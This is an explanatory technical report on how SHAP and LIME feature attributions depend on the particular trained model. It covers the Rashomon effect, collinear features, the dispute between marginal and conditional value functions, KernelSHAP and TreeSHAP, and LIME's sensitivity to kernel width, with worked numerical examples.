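# SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM: how feature attributions depend on one trained model

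## Background: one trained model, one explanation

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each assigns a number to every part of an input (an applicant's income, a word in a review, a region of a photograph) to show how much that part mattered to the output. Analysts use them when a model is too large to read directly, such as a credit model made of several hundred decision trees or an image network with millions of weights.

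A model here is a function that takes the values of its input variables, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the label "cat". A training program starts from examples with known outcomes, such as ten thousand old loans and whether each borrower repaid. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions come close to those outcomes, using a loss function to measure how far off they are. The developer then tests the model on examples not used in training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy.

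In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) distinguish an algorithm from a model. An algorithm is the procedure that takes a data set and returns a model, which is a single function. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain a given model and do not examine what other models the same algorithm could have returned.

### Local and global attributions

A feature's attribution is the number a method assigns to it. A local attribution helps explain the model's output for a single input, such as one applicant's score. A global attribution summarises how much a feature matters to the model across many inputs, such as all applicants. LIME and Grad-CAM give local attributions. SHAP does too, but analysts routinely turn its attributions into global ones, usually by taking the mean absolute value for each feature over all cases, as in *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and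 colleagues, 2023).

Dropping the signs keeps positive and negative attributions from canceling out. If income raises one applicant's score by five points and lowers another's by five, the plain average is zero, which would suggest that the model ignores income. The average of the absolute values is five, but this global figure doesn't show whether a high income helped or hurt.

Sorting the features by attribution, largest first, gives a ranking. Readers of a SHAP chart often remember little besides the order of the bars, but small differences in attribution can change that order. For example, if two features have attributions of 0.41 and 0.40 in one model and 0.40 and 0.41 in the next, their order reverses even though each attribution changed by only 0.01.

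### Where chance enters training

Running the same training program twice on the same data can produce two different models. A neural network's weights start at random values, because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The program then works through the data in small batches, in shuffled order. Each batch changes the weights slightly, and the same batches in a different order lead to different weights. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step.

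Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, class all of these as algorithmic sources of variation, separate from hardware and software sources. Parallel processors, for example, may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then makes the sums differ in their last digits.

Computers draw their "random" numbers from a generator whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. Reusing a seed reproduces the initial weights, shuffles and dropout, so training is repeatable apart from those hardware and software effects. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write this as f = train(s), where f is the model the training procedure returns for seed s. A program can also use several seeds. The language-model runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) have one for the initial weights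 and another for the order of the data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used separate seeds to isolate each source of randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only the initial weights, only the data order or only the dropout varied, and further pools in which everything varied together.

A random forest gets its randomness from growing each decision tree on a random resample of the cases and letting it choose among a random subset of the features. Gradient boosting, the usual choice for tabular data, builds its trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors, and it can work without any randomness. According to the documentation of XGBoost, a popular boosting library, some settings limit each tree to a random share of the rows or columns, but they all default to 1, meaning the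 full data. With those defaults, changing the seed has almost no effect. The same is true of logistic regression, whose training is deterministic once the training set is fixed, according to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025).

A deterministic training procedure reproduces the same model only while the data and settings stay the same. Refreshing the data or changing a setting produces a new model, as Caraker and colleagues point out, and the new model may rank its features differently. Unless qualified, "retraining" here means training again with the same data and settings but a different seed.

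Attribution methods can have their own random seeds. LIME draws random samples around the input, and some versions of SHAP also use random sampling to estimate their scores, so a second run on the same model can return slightly different numbers. This explainer noise is unrelated to retraining, and drawing more samples reduces it.

### Many models, one accuracy

This matters mainly because different training runs can end at different functions. Breiman (2001), a statistician who helped invent decision trees and random forests, argued that they often do. He wrote of "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate, and called this the Rashomon effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give incompatible accounts of one crime.

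His plainest case was a regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within one per cent of the best. He wrote out three example equations. Two of them shared one variable, and the third shared none with either. He observed that each equation leads to a different conclusion about which variables are important. He also recalled training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

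Later authors turned the effect into a set. Choose a class of models F, a loss L and a small margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model f in F with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where f* is the best model in the class. Fisher and colleagues measure the margin from a chosen reference model instead, for instance the decision rule that a hospital already uses. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a systematic review of 80 papers, go further. In their definition two models belong together if they perform similarly on every measure that the developer cares about, and loss need not be the only one. They also sort the choices behind a model into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, and the random seed is their standard example of an arbitrary choice.

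The choice of ε is a matter of judgement, and raising it can add models to the set but never remove them. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues use an empirical version. They train the network many times and keep the runs within ε of the best run, which finds only the good models that one training procedure reaches. For simpler model classes, the complete set can sometimes be computed. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, cites algorithms that enumerate or represent it for decision trees and generalised linear models.

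One reason so many models tie is that outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical files can fare differently, so no model predicts perfectly, and the leftover error hides small differences between models. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that noise makes the loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so complex models overfit; the developer responds by restricting training to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The size of the test set also limits how small a difference can be detected. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on 1,000 test cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be up to two and a half points higher or lower.

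Noise is probably not the only cause. Rudin notes that the effect may be weaker in image recognition, where a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, than in noisy problems such as predicting ozone levels or manhole fires. But an image network may have several times more adjustable weights than training pictures, so many different settings of the weights can fit the pictures. The remaining cause lies in the features themselves and does the most damage to rankings.

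### Two features that are nearly copies

Features are collinear when they correlate so strongly that a model can use one in place of another. For example, Caraker and colleagues use a breast-cancer data set in which one measure of tumour perimeter and one of tumour area have a correlation of 0.98. Both increase with tumour size, so a model that already uses the perimeter gains little from the area.

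Take two such features, x1 and x2, and standardise them, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Consider three models:

| Model | Prediction | Features it uses | Prediction at x1 = x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2·x1 | x1 only | 2 |
| B | 2·x2 | x2 only | 2 |
| C | x1 + x2 | both equally | 2 |

For a person one standard deviation above average on both features, all three models predict 2. Somebody who saw only the predictions could not tell the models apart. But changing x2 has no effect on A's output, while it changes B's output by twice the change in x2.

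How close the three models' errors are over a whole population depends on the correlation between x1 and x2. Suppose that the correlation is 0.99 and that the true outcome is x1 + x2 plus random noise with a variance of 1. Model C then has a mean squared error of 1.00, all from the noise. Models A and B miss by an additional x1 − x2, whose variance is 2·(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so their error is 1.02. With a margin of ε = 0.05, all three belong to the Rashomon set. So do many others, because any model of the form a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 has an error of 1 + 0.02·(a − 1)², which stays inside the margin for every a between about −0.58 and 2.58. Even 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 qualifies, although it gives x2 a negative coefficient. If the correlation is only 0.5, A and B have an error of 2.00, twice that of C, and neither belongs to the set.

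The three models do disagree about some people. For x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.9, an ordinary gap at this correlation, A predicts 2.2, B 1.8 and C 2.0. Ganesh and colleagues call such conflicts predictive multiplicity and distinguish them from conflicts between explanations. The person with x1 = x2 = 1 is a useful test case because A, B and C make the same prediction, so any difference between their explanations comes from how the models use their features.

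Collinearity also undermines the common reading of a coefficient as the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed. Perimeter, for example, does not increase by a standard deviation while area stays the same. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (2024) calls the assumption that other features stay fixed unrealistic for collinear data.

The example is a simplification, because ordinary least-squares regression would not switch between A, B and C from seed to seed. It has a single solution unless the two features are exact copies. The three formulas represent what more flexible models can do with a collinear pair, and they make it easy to see which features each one uses.

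### Faithful, stable and decisive

Suppose a lender trains one model, explains it, and retrains it the following month. Three requirements on the explanation seem reasonable. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the particular model it explains. It is stable if it stays the same when an equally good retrained model replaces the original. It is decisive if it ranks every pair of features, without ties or abstentions.

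Models A and B show how these requirements can conflict. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for A and x2 first for B. A lender whose first run gave A and whose second gave B therefore has to report that the order has reversed, even though the predictions have hardly changed. Caraker and colleagues, who set out this framework, prove that no ranking can meet all three requirements when equally good models order a pair of features in opposite ways.

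Caraker and colleagues call a ranking "complete" if it settles every pair. Much of the literature on SHAP uses "completeness" to mean that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Caraker and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote. To avoid confusion, this report uses "decisive" for the first meaning and "efficiency", another common name, for the second.

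## What SHAP computes

For a given input, SHAP takes the difference between the model's output and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Models A, B and C all have an average prediction of 0 and predict 2 at x1 = x2 = 1, so in each case SHAP divides a difference of 2 between x1 and x2.

SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the model's input features using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should split what they earn together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, and other researchers had already applied it to model predictions before SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and a faster way to estimate each feature's share.

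### An average over orders

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a small example: a model that gives a patient a risk score of 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above average, and SHAP explains that difference.

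Suppose a doctor learns about the fever first. Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so the expected score rises from 20 to 40. Learning about the cough then raises it to 80. The fever therefore adds 20 points and the cough adds 40. If the doctor learns about the cough first, these amounts are swapped. Shapley's rule averages over both orders and gives each symptom 30 points. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points themselves, an equal split was the most common answer.

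For the general case, let v(S) be the expected output for someone who knows only the features in the set S, often called a coalition. With M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, including the empty set. The term in square brackets is what j adds when it joins S. The weight w(S) is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the features after j in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, describe the players as arriving one at a time, each demanding as payment whatever it adds.

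With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after either one of the other two, and 1/3 for joining last. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ(1) = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

### The axioms

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅), which is the prediction minus the average prediction.
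- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the attributions by the same constant.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Because of efficiency, SHAP values have the same unit as the model's output. If a credit model predicts a 12 per cent chance of default and its average prediction is 5 per cent, the attributions sum to seven percentage points. When two retrained models make the same prediction for an applicant and have the same average prediction, their attributions have the same sum. If income's attribution is lower in one model, the other features' attributions must therefore be higher in total.

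Linearity makes SHAP practical for ensembles because a program can explain each of 500 trees separately and add up the results. Linearity also applies to averages of models. Model C is the average of A and B, so its SHAP values are the average of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties, including one called consistency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Some older importance measures for trees violate this requirement. Suppose the risk model above is changed to add ten points for any cough, so that a patient with both symptoms scores 90. The SHAP value of the cough rises from 30 to 35, and that of the fever stays at 30. But Lundberg and colleagues show that "gain", a common measure that credits each feature with the reduction in error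 from its splits, gives the cough less importance than before.

All of these guarantees concern v and say nothing about how to define it. That choice can change the attributions a great deal.

### Two meanings of "absent"

Most models cannot run with a feature such as x2 left out, so SHAP averages the output over values that the absent features might take. There are two common ways to choose those values.

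The marginal value function draws them from the background sample without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where x_S stands for the explained input's values for the features in S, and X_rest for random values of all the others. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the present features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose an applicant is 22 and S contains only age. The marginal version changes the age to 22 in every row of the background sample and averages the model's predictions. Some of the changed rows will describe a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. The conditional version averages the predictions over 22-year-olds only. The marginal version is also called "interventional", and the conditional version "observational".

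The two versions agree if the features are independent but generally differ if they are correlated, in which case the conditional version is much harder to compute. Few rows match an applicant exactly on several features, so the analyst has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones. Aas and colleagues offer several methods, such as assuming a normal distribution or giving more weight to the background rows most like the applicant.

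In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function. They then assume independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one.

### SHAP values for models A, B and C

For the person with x1 = x2 = 1, v(∅) is 0 in every case. The other values follow from the three models' formulas. In the marginal version, an absent feature averages 0. In the conditional version, if both features are Gaussian and one equals 1, the expected value of the other is ρ, their correlation.

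| Model | Value function | v({x1}) | v({x2}) | v({x1, x2}) | SHAP values (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2·x1 | marginal | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| B: 2·x2 | marginal | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| C: x1 + x2 | marginal | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| A: 2·x1 | conditional | 2 | 2ρ | 2 | (2 − ρ, ρ) |
| B: 2·x2 | conditional | 2ρ | 2 | 2 | (ρ, 2 − ρ) |
| C: x1 + x2 | conditional | 1 + ρ | 1 + ρ | 2 | (1, 1) |

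The conditional values for A are averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Feature x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 2 − 2ρ if it comes second, so its value is 2 − ρ. Feature x2 adds 2ρ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is ρ.

In the marginal version, the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. The correlation plays no part, so A and B get opposite explanations however similar the two features are. For the conditional version, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model b1·x1 + b2·x2 with standardised features:

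φ(1) = b1·x1 + (ρ/2) · (b2·x1 − b1·x2),

and the same with the indices swapped for φ(2). With ρ = 0.9, model A gets (1.1, 0.9) and model B gets (0.9, 1.1). The gap between the two features has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, but the order still reverses. It does so for any correlation below 1, and only exact copies tie. Each model also gives credit to a feature that it does not use: x2 receives 0.9 of the two points in model A.

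Conditional SHAP reverses the order of the features for only some people. For a person with x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.9, again with ρ = 0.9, marginal SHAP gives (2.2, 0) for A and (0, 1.8) for B, a complete reversal. Conditional SHAP gives (1.39, 0.81) for A and (0.99, 0.81) for B, so x1 comes first in both because its higher value outweighs the difference between the models.

### The dispute over the two value functions

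Aas and colleagues argue for the conditional version because they think v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction given only the features in S. Under squared error, that estimate is the conditional expectation. The marginal version ignores what the known features imply about the others. It also runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a fourteen-year-old with a driving licence. Training does not constrain the model's predictions for such combinations, but the SHAP values depend partly on those predictions.

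Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using an example much like model A. Two binary features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional SHAP gives half of that difference to the ignored feature. The dummy axiom still holds because it applies to v, and the second feature does contribute to v, since someone who knows only that feature can infer the first and therefore the output. But a user who asks which features the model responds to would want the ignored feature to get zero.

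Their deeper argument is causal and depends on separating a person's real attributes from the numbers a program receives as input. A person's income and debt may influence each other, but someone can change the program's income field without changing the debt field, and the output depends only on what the fields contain. To measure the effect of fixing some inputs, one should therefore use the marginal value function, which lets the other inputs vary as they usually do, without conditioning on the fixed ones.

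Rozenfeld shows that with two features, conditional SHAP is the average of two causal accounts, one in which x1 causes x2 and one in which x2 causes x1. The data may not support either account. He accepts that marginal SHAP runs the model on unrealistic inputs, but regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can often reduce.

Both camps ran experiments, but each experiment tests how well software approximates a definition and cannot show which definition is better. Aas and colleagues simulated three correlated features and a linear model, and found that ordinary marginal SHAP was less accurate than all of their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone motion data 1,000 times and found smaller errors for the marginal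 version. They measured error against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They illustrate the case for the marginal version with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then set the top features to their averages one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model marginal SHAP measures exactly the effect of setting one input to its average. But that effect is what matters to someone who wants to know what drove the model's prediction.

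For the conditional version, the researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP rankings recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP rankings did, because conditional SHAP spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment cares more about the disease than about one fitted model. However, the researchers got similar results by applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

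Crediting features that a model doesn't use can also help an auditor. In a third example, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, and conditional SHAP still gave it importance because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. The same effect could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a protected attribute its developers removed, though a simple correlation analysis might too.

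Another option is to specify the causal relations between the features, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds into the value function. According to the paper, the result for a linear model matches the marginal version if a common cause produces the correlation between two features, and the conditional version if the features influence each other. Analysts seldom know which of these is true.

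The case for the marginal version is stronger when explaining one particular model, because it gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. The conditional version narrows the difference between A and B by mixing in information about the data, but does not remove it. Caraker and colleagues prove that their impossibility theorem still applies to the conditional version when features have equal causal effects.

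### KernelSHAP: a regression over coalitions

The Shapley formula needs v(S) for every set of features. M features form 2^M sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which avoids computing most of these values and can explain any model whose output a program can query.

It rests on the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. Suppose one tries to predict the value of each coalition by adding up a fixed number for each member. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

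Σ k(S) · [v(S) − φ(0) − Σ φ(j)]²,

where φ(0) is the average prediction, the inner sum runs over the features j in S, and the weight is

k(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)].

C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fit to be exact there and so guarantees efficiency. Among the rest, the smallest and largest coalitions have the largest weights. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less.

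We can check this on Model A, using conditional values at ρ = 0.9. The coalitions {x1} and {x2} have values 2 and 1.8, but the two attributions must add up to 2. Because the coalitions have equal weights, the best fit subtracts 0.9 from each value, which gives (1.1, 0.9), as before.

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to those sampled. For each sampled coalition, it keeps the present features at their actual values, fills in the absent ones from rows of the background sample, and averages the model's outputs. Standard KernelSHAP is therefore a marginal method. Aas and colleagues made conditional versions by changing only how the absent features are filled in.

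This sampling adds explainer noise, and the method is also slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 predictions on a credit data set with ten features, using 100 background rows and at most 1,024 coalitions. Explaining each prediction took up to 102,400 model evaluations, and one such experiment ran for about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

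### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

For decision trees and their ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster method, TreeSHAP, which sends a case down the tree. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions in a single pass by tracking how many of each size reach each leaf. Handling each coalition separately would take time proportional to 2^M. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, TreeSHAP's running time grows as T·L·D². An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

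Without random sampling of coalitions, repeated runs give identical values. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reach low-noise values for their 333-feature kidney-disease dataset.

The averaging rule just described, known as path-dependent TreeSHAP, is exact only in a qualified sense, because it is neither the marginal nor the conditional value function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows this with two trees that compute the same function of two features, u and w. Both return 2.03 if w is negative. If w is positive, they return 1 for negative u and 2 for positive u. One tree splits on w first, and the other on u.

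In the example, 27 per cent of cases have negative u and positive w. Both trees predict 1 for these cases, which is 0.74 below average. The path-dependent rule gives −0.49 for u and −0.25 for w in the tree that splits on w first, and −0.29 for u and −0.45 for w in the other. The larger attribution switches from u to w, although the two trees make the same prediction for every input. Training could plausibly produce either tree, because they score almost equally on the criteria used to choose splits. With this version of TreeSHAP, retraining could therefore change the ranking of features even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

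A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses a background sample to compute marginal values. For both trees, it gives −0.395 for u and −0.345 for w. Its running time grows with the number of background rows, and the documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. The 2019 software used the path-dependent version by default, but by 2023 the interventional version had become the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated, so a published TreeSHAP ranking is hard to interpret unless the version is reported.

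### What marginal SHAP depends on

With K background rows z1, …, zK, the marginal value function is

v(S) = (1/K) · [f(x_S, z1_rest) + … + f(x_S, zK_rest)].

Each term is the model's output for an input that takes some values from the person being explained and the rest from a background row. The model's weights, tree structure and training history do not appear in these terms. For a given input, exact marginal SHAP values therefore depend only on the model's input-output function and the background sample. Two models that return the same output for every input get the same values, even if they work differently inside.

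If two retrained models get different exact marginal values for the same person and background sample, they must therefore disagree on at least one of the mixed inputs. Models A and B agree at (1, 1), but at (1, −1) A predicts 2 and B predicts −2. When the correlation is 0.99, a gap of 2 between x1 and x2 is 14 standard deviations, so no test set will contain such a person. Marginal SHAP can still use that input by combining x1 = 1 from the person being explained with x2 = −1 from a background row. Two models can have nearly equal accuracy and opposite SHAP rankings because accuracy depends on realistic cases, while marginal SHAP also depends on combinations that the data almost never contain.

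SHAP values also depend on the background sample. Suppose a lender replaces it with one in which x1 averages 0.5 and x2 still averages 0. Model C's marginal values at (1, 1) then change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), so x2 now ranks above x1 even though the model hasn't changed. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background distribution as part of the definition of what SHAP estimates. Comparing SHAP rankings before and after retraining makes sense only if the background stays the same.

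### From local values to a global ranking

A global SHAP ranking usually sorts the features by mean absolute SHAP value, the measure that Caraker and colleagues use in their experiments with boosted trees. For the three example models, with Gaussian features and a large number of cases, the results are:

| Model | Marginal (x1, x2) | Conditional at ρ = 0.9 (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.60, 0) | (1.00, 0.72) |
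| B | (0, 1.60) | (0.72, 1.00) |
| C | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.85, 0.85) |

The reversal remains after averaging over a population. For the person at (1.1, 0.9), conditional SHAP ranks x1 first for both A and B, but across the population it ranks x1 first for A and x2 first for B.

After taking absolute values, the global figures also no longer satisfy two of the axioms. They don't add up to a prediction minus an average, and they aren't linear. Model C is the average of A and B, but its conditional figure is 0.85, slightly below the 0.86 average of their figures.

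When each feature gets a single global attribution, a small effect on everyone can look the same as a large effect on a few people. Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality model on data from 14,407 people and found many medical tests with low global attributions that greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people with extreme results. They recommend plotting one dot per person for each feature, which shows the size, frequency and direction of its effects.

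## What LIME computes

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs around one input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a year before SHAP. Like KernelSHAP, LIME works with any model whose output a program can query.

### From altered copies to coefficients

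1. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random selection of features changed or removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original input.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using these weights and no more than K features.
5. Report the coefficients.

The linear model does not use the copies' actual values. Each copy z has a list z′ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature that the copy shares with the original. For a classifier, f is the probability of one class. The explanation of input x is the linear model g that minimises

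Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the copies, and each term measures how badly g reproduces f on one copy. D is a distance, which the kernel π turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

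Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso to add features one at a time until there are K, then fit the coefficients by least squares. The public software can also skip this selection and fit all features by ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, though the shrinkage is negligible with thousands of copies.

### Tables, text and images

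For tabular data, the software by default splits each feature into four bins at its quartiles. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value within that bin. A feature counts as unchanged if its new value falls in the same bin as the original. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000", and two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that binning also makes explanations change abruptly when a value crosses a bin boundary. If users turn binning off, each coefficient is a local slope per standard deviation of the feature, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

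For text, LIME chooses at random how many distinct words to delete and which ones, then removes every occurrence of each. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. One explanation gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

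For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings. The software makes 1,000 copies of the picture, and in each copy every patch independently has an equal chance of being kept or painted over in its average colour. LIME then highlights the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. With 100 patches, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 of them painted over, so the model hardly ever runs on an image with only one patch missing. Using patches also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

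### Kernel width

Suppose that a model returns f(x) = x³ − 3x for a single standardised feature, and that LIME explains the prediction at x = 0 without binning. To keep the arithmetic short, take only five samples:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The function falls across the middle three points, but the line through the outer two rises. By symmetry, the weighted least-squares slope is Σ w·x·f(x) / Σ w·x², where w is each point's weight.

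| Kernel width σ | Weight at distance 1 | Weight at distance 2 | Coefficient of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | almost 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Raising x appears to lower the output when the kernel is narrow and to raise it when the kernel is wide. The kernel width can also change how the features rank. If the model is f = x³ − 3x + u, and LIME samples the second feature u independently and symmetrically around 0, the coefficient of u is 1 at every width. Then x ranks first at σ = 1 and second at σ = 2.

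None of these coefficients is the true slope at x = 0, which is −3. With many evenly spread samples, the coefficient would be the model's slope averaged over a neighbourhood, 1.5σ² − 3, which approaches −3 as the kernel narrows and changes sign at a width of about 1.4. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that, with enough samples, LIME without binning gives the same result as SmoothGrad, a method that averages slopes at random points near the input.

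Real models show the same effect. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explained one document at many widths. The word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists it among the settings that users must tune.

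The default for tabular data makes "local" a generous description. The squared distance is the number of features that have left their bins, and the software's kernel is exp(−D² / 2σ²). *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as three quarters of the square root of the number of features. A copy in which every feature has left its bin then still has 41 per cent of the full weight, however many features there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which makes it 51 per cent.)

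Such distant copies can lead LIME to credit features that the model doesn't use near the input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses x1 and x2 when x6 is negative, and x3 and x4 when it is positive. For a person with a negative x6, both LIME and SHAP can give credit to x3 and x4.

### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of copies grows, default tabular LIME without feature selection settles on fixed coefficients, and they derived a formula for them. For a wide kernel and four bins, it reduces to

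β(j) = (4/3) · (E[f | feature j in its original bin] − E[f]),

where both averages are over LIME's random copies. The coefficient compares the model's average output when feature j stays in its bin with its average output overall. SHAP makes a similar comparison for a feature that joins first, but it also averages over the cases in which the feature joins later.

For any width, the full formula implies that the coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of the models' coefficients, and that a feature the model never uses gets zero. A feature the model uses can also get zero. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is its weight times the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average of the other bins' averages. This difference can be zero if the input lies in the middle bin. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each spread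 evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, LIME gave the features clearly non-zero coefficients, but with five bins, all ten coefficients for the same input were almost zero.

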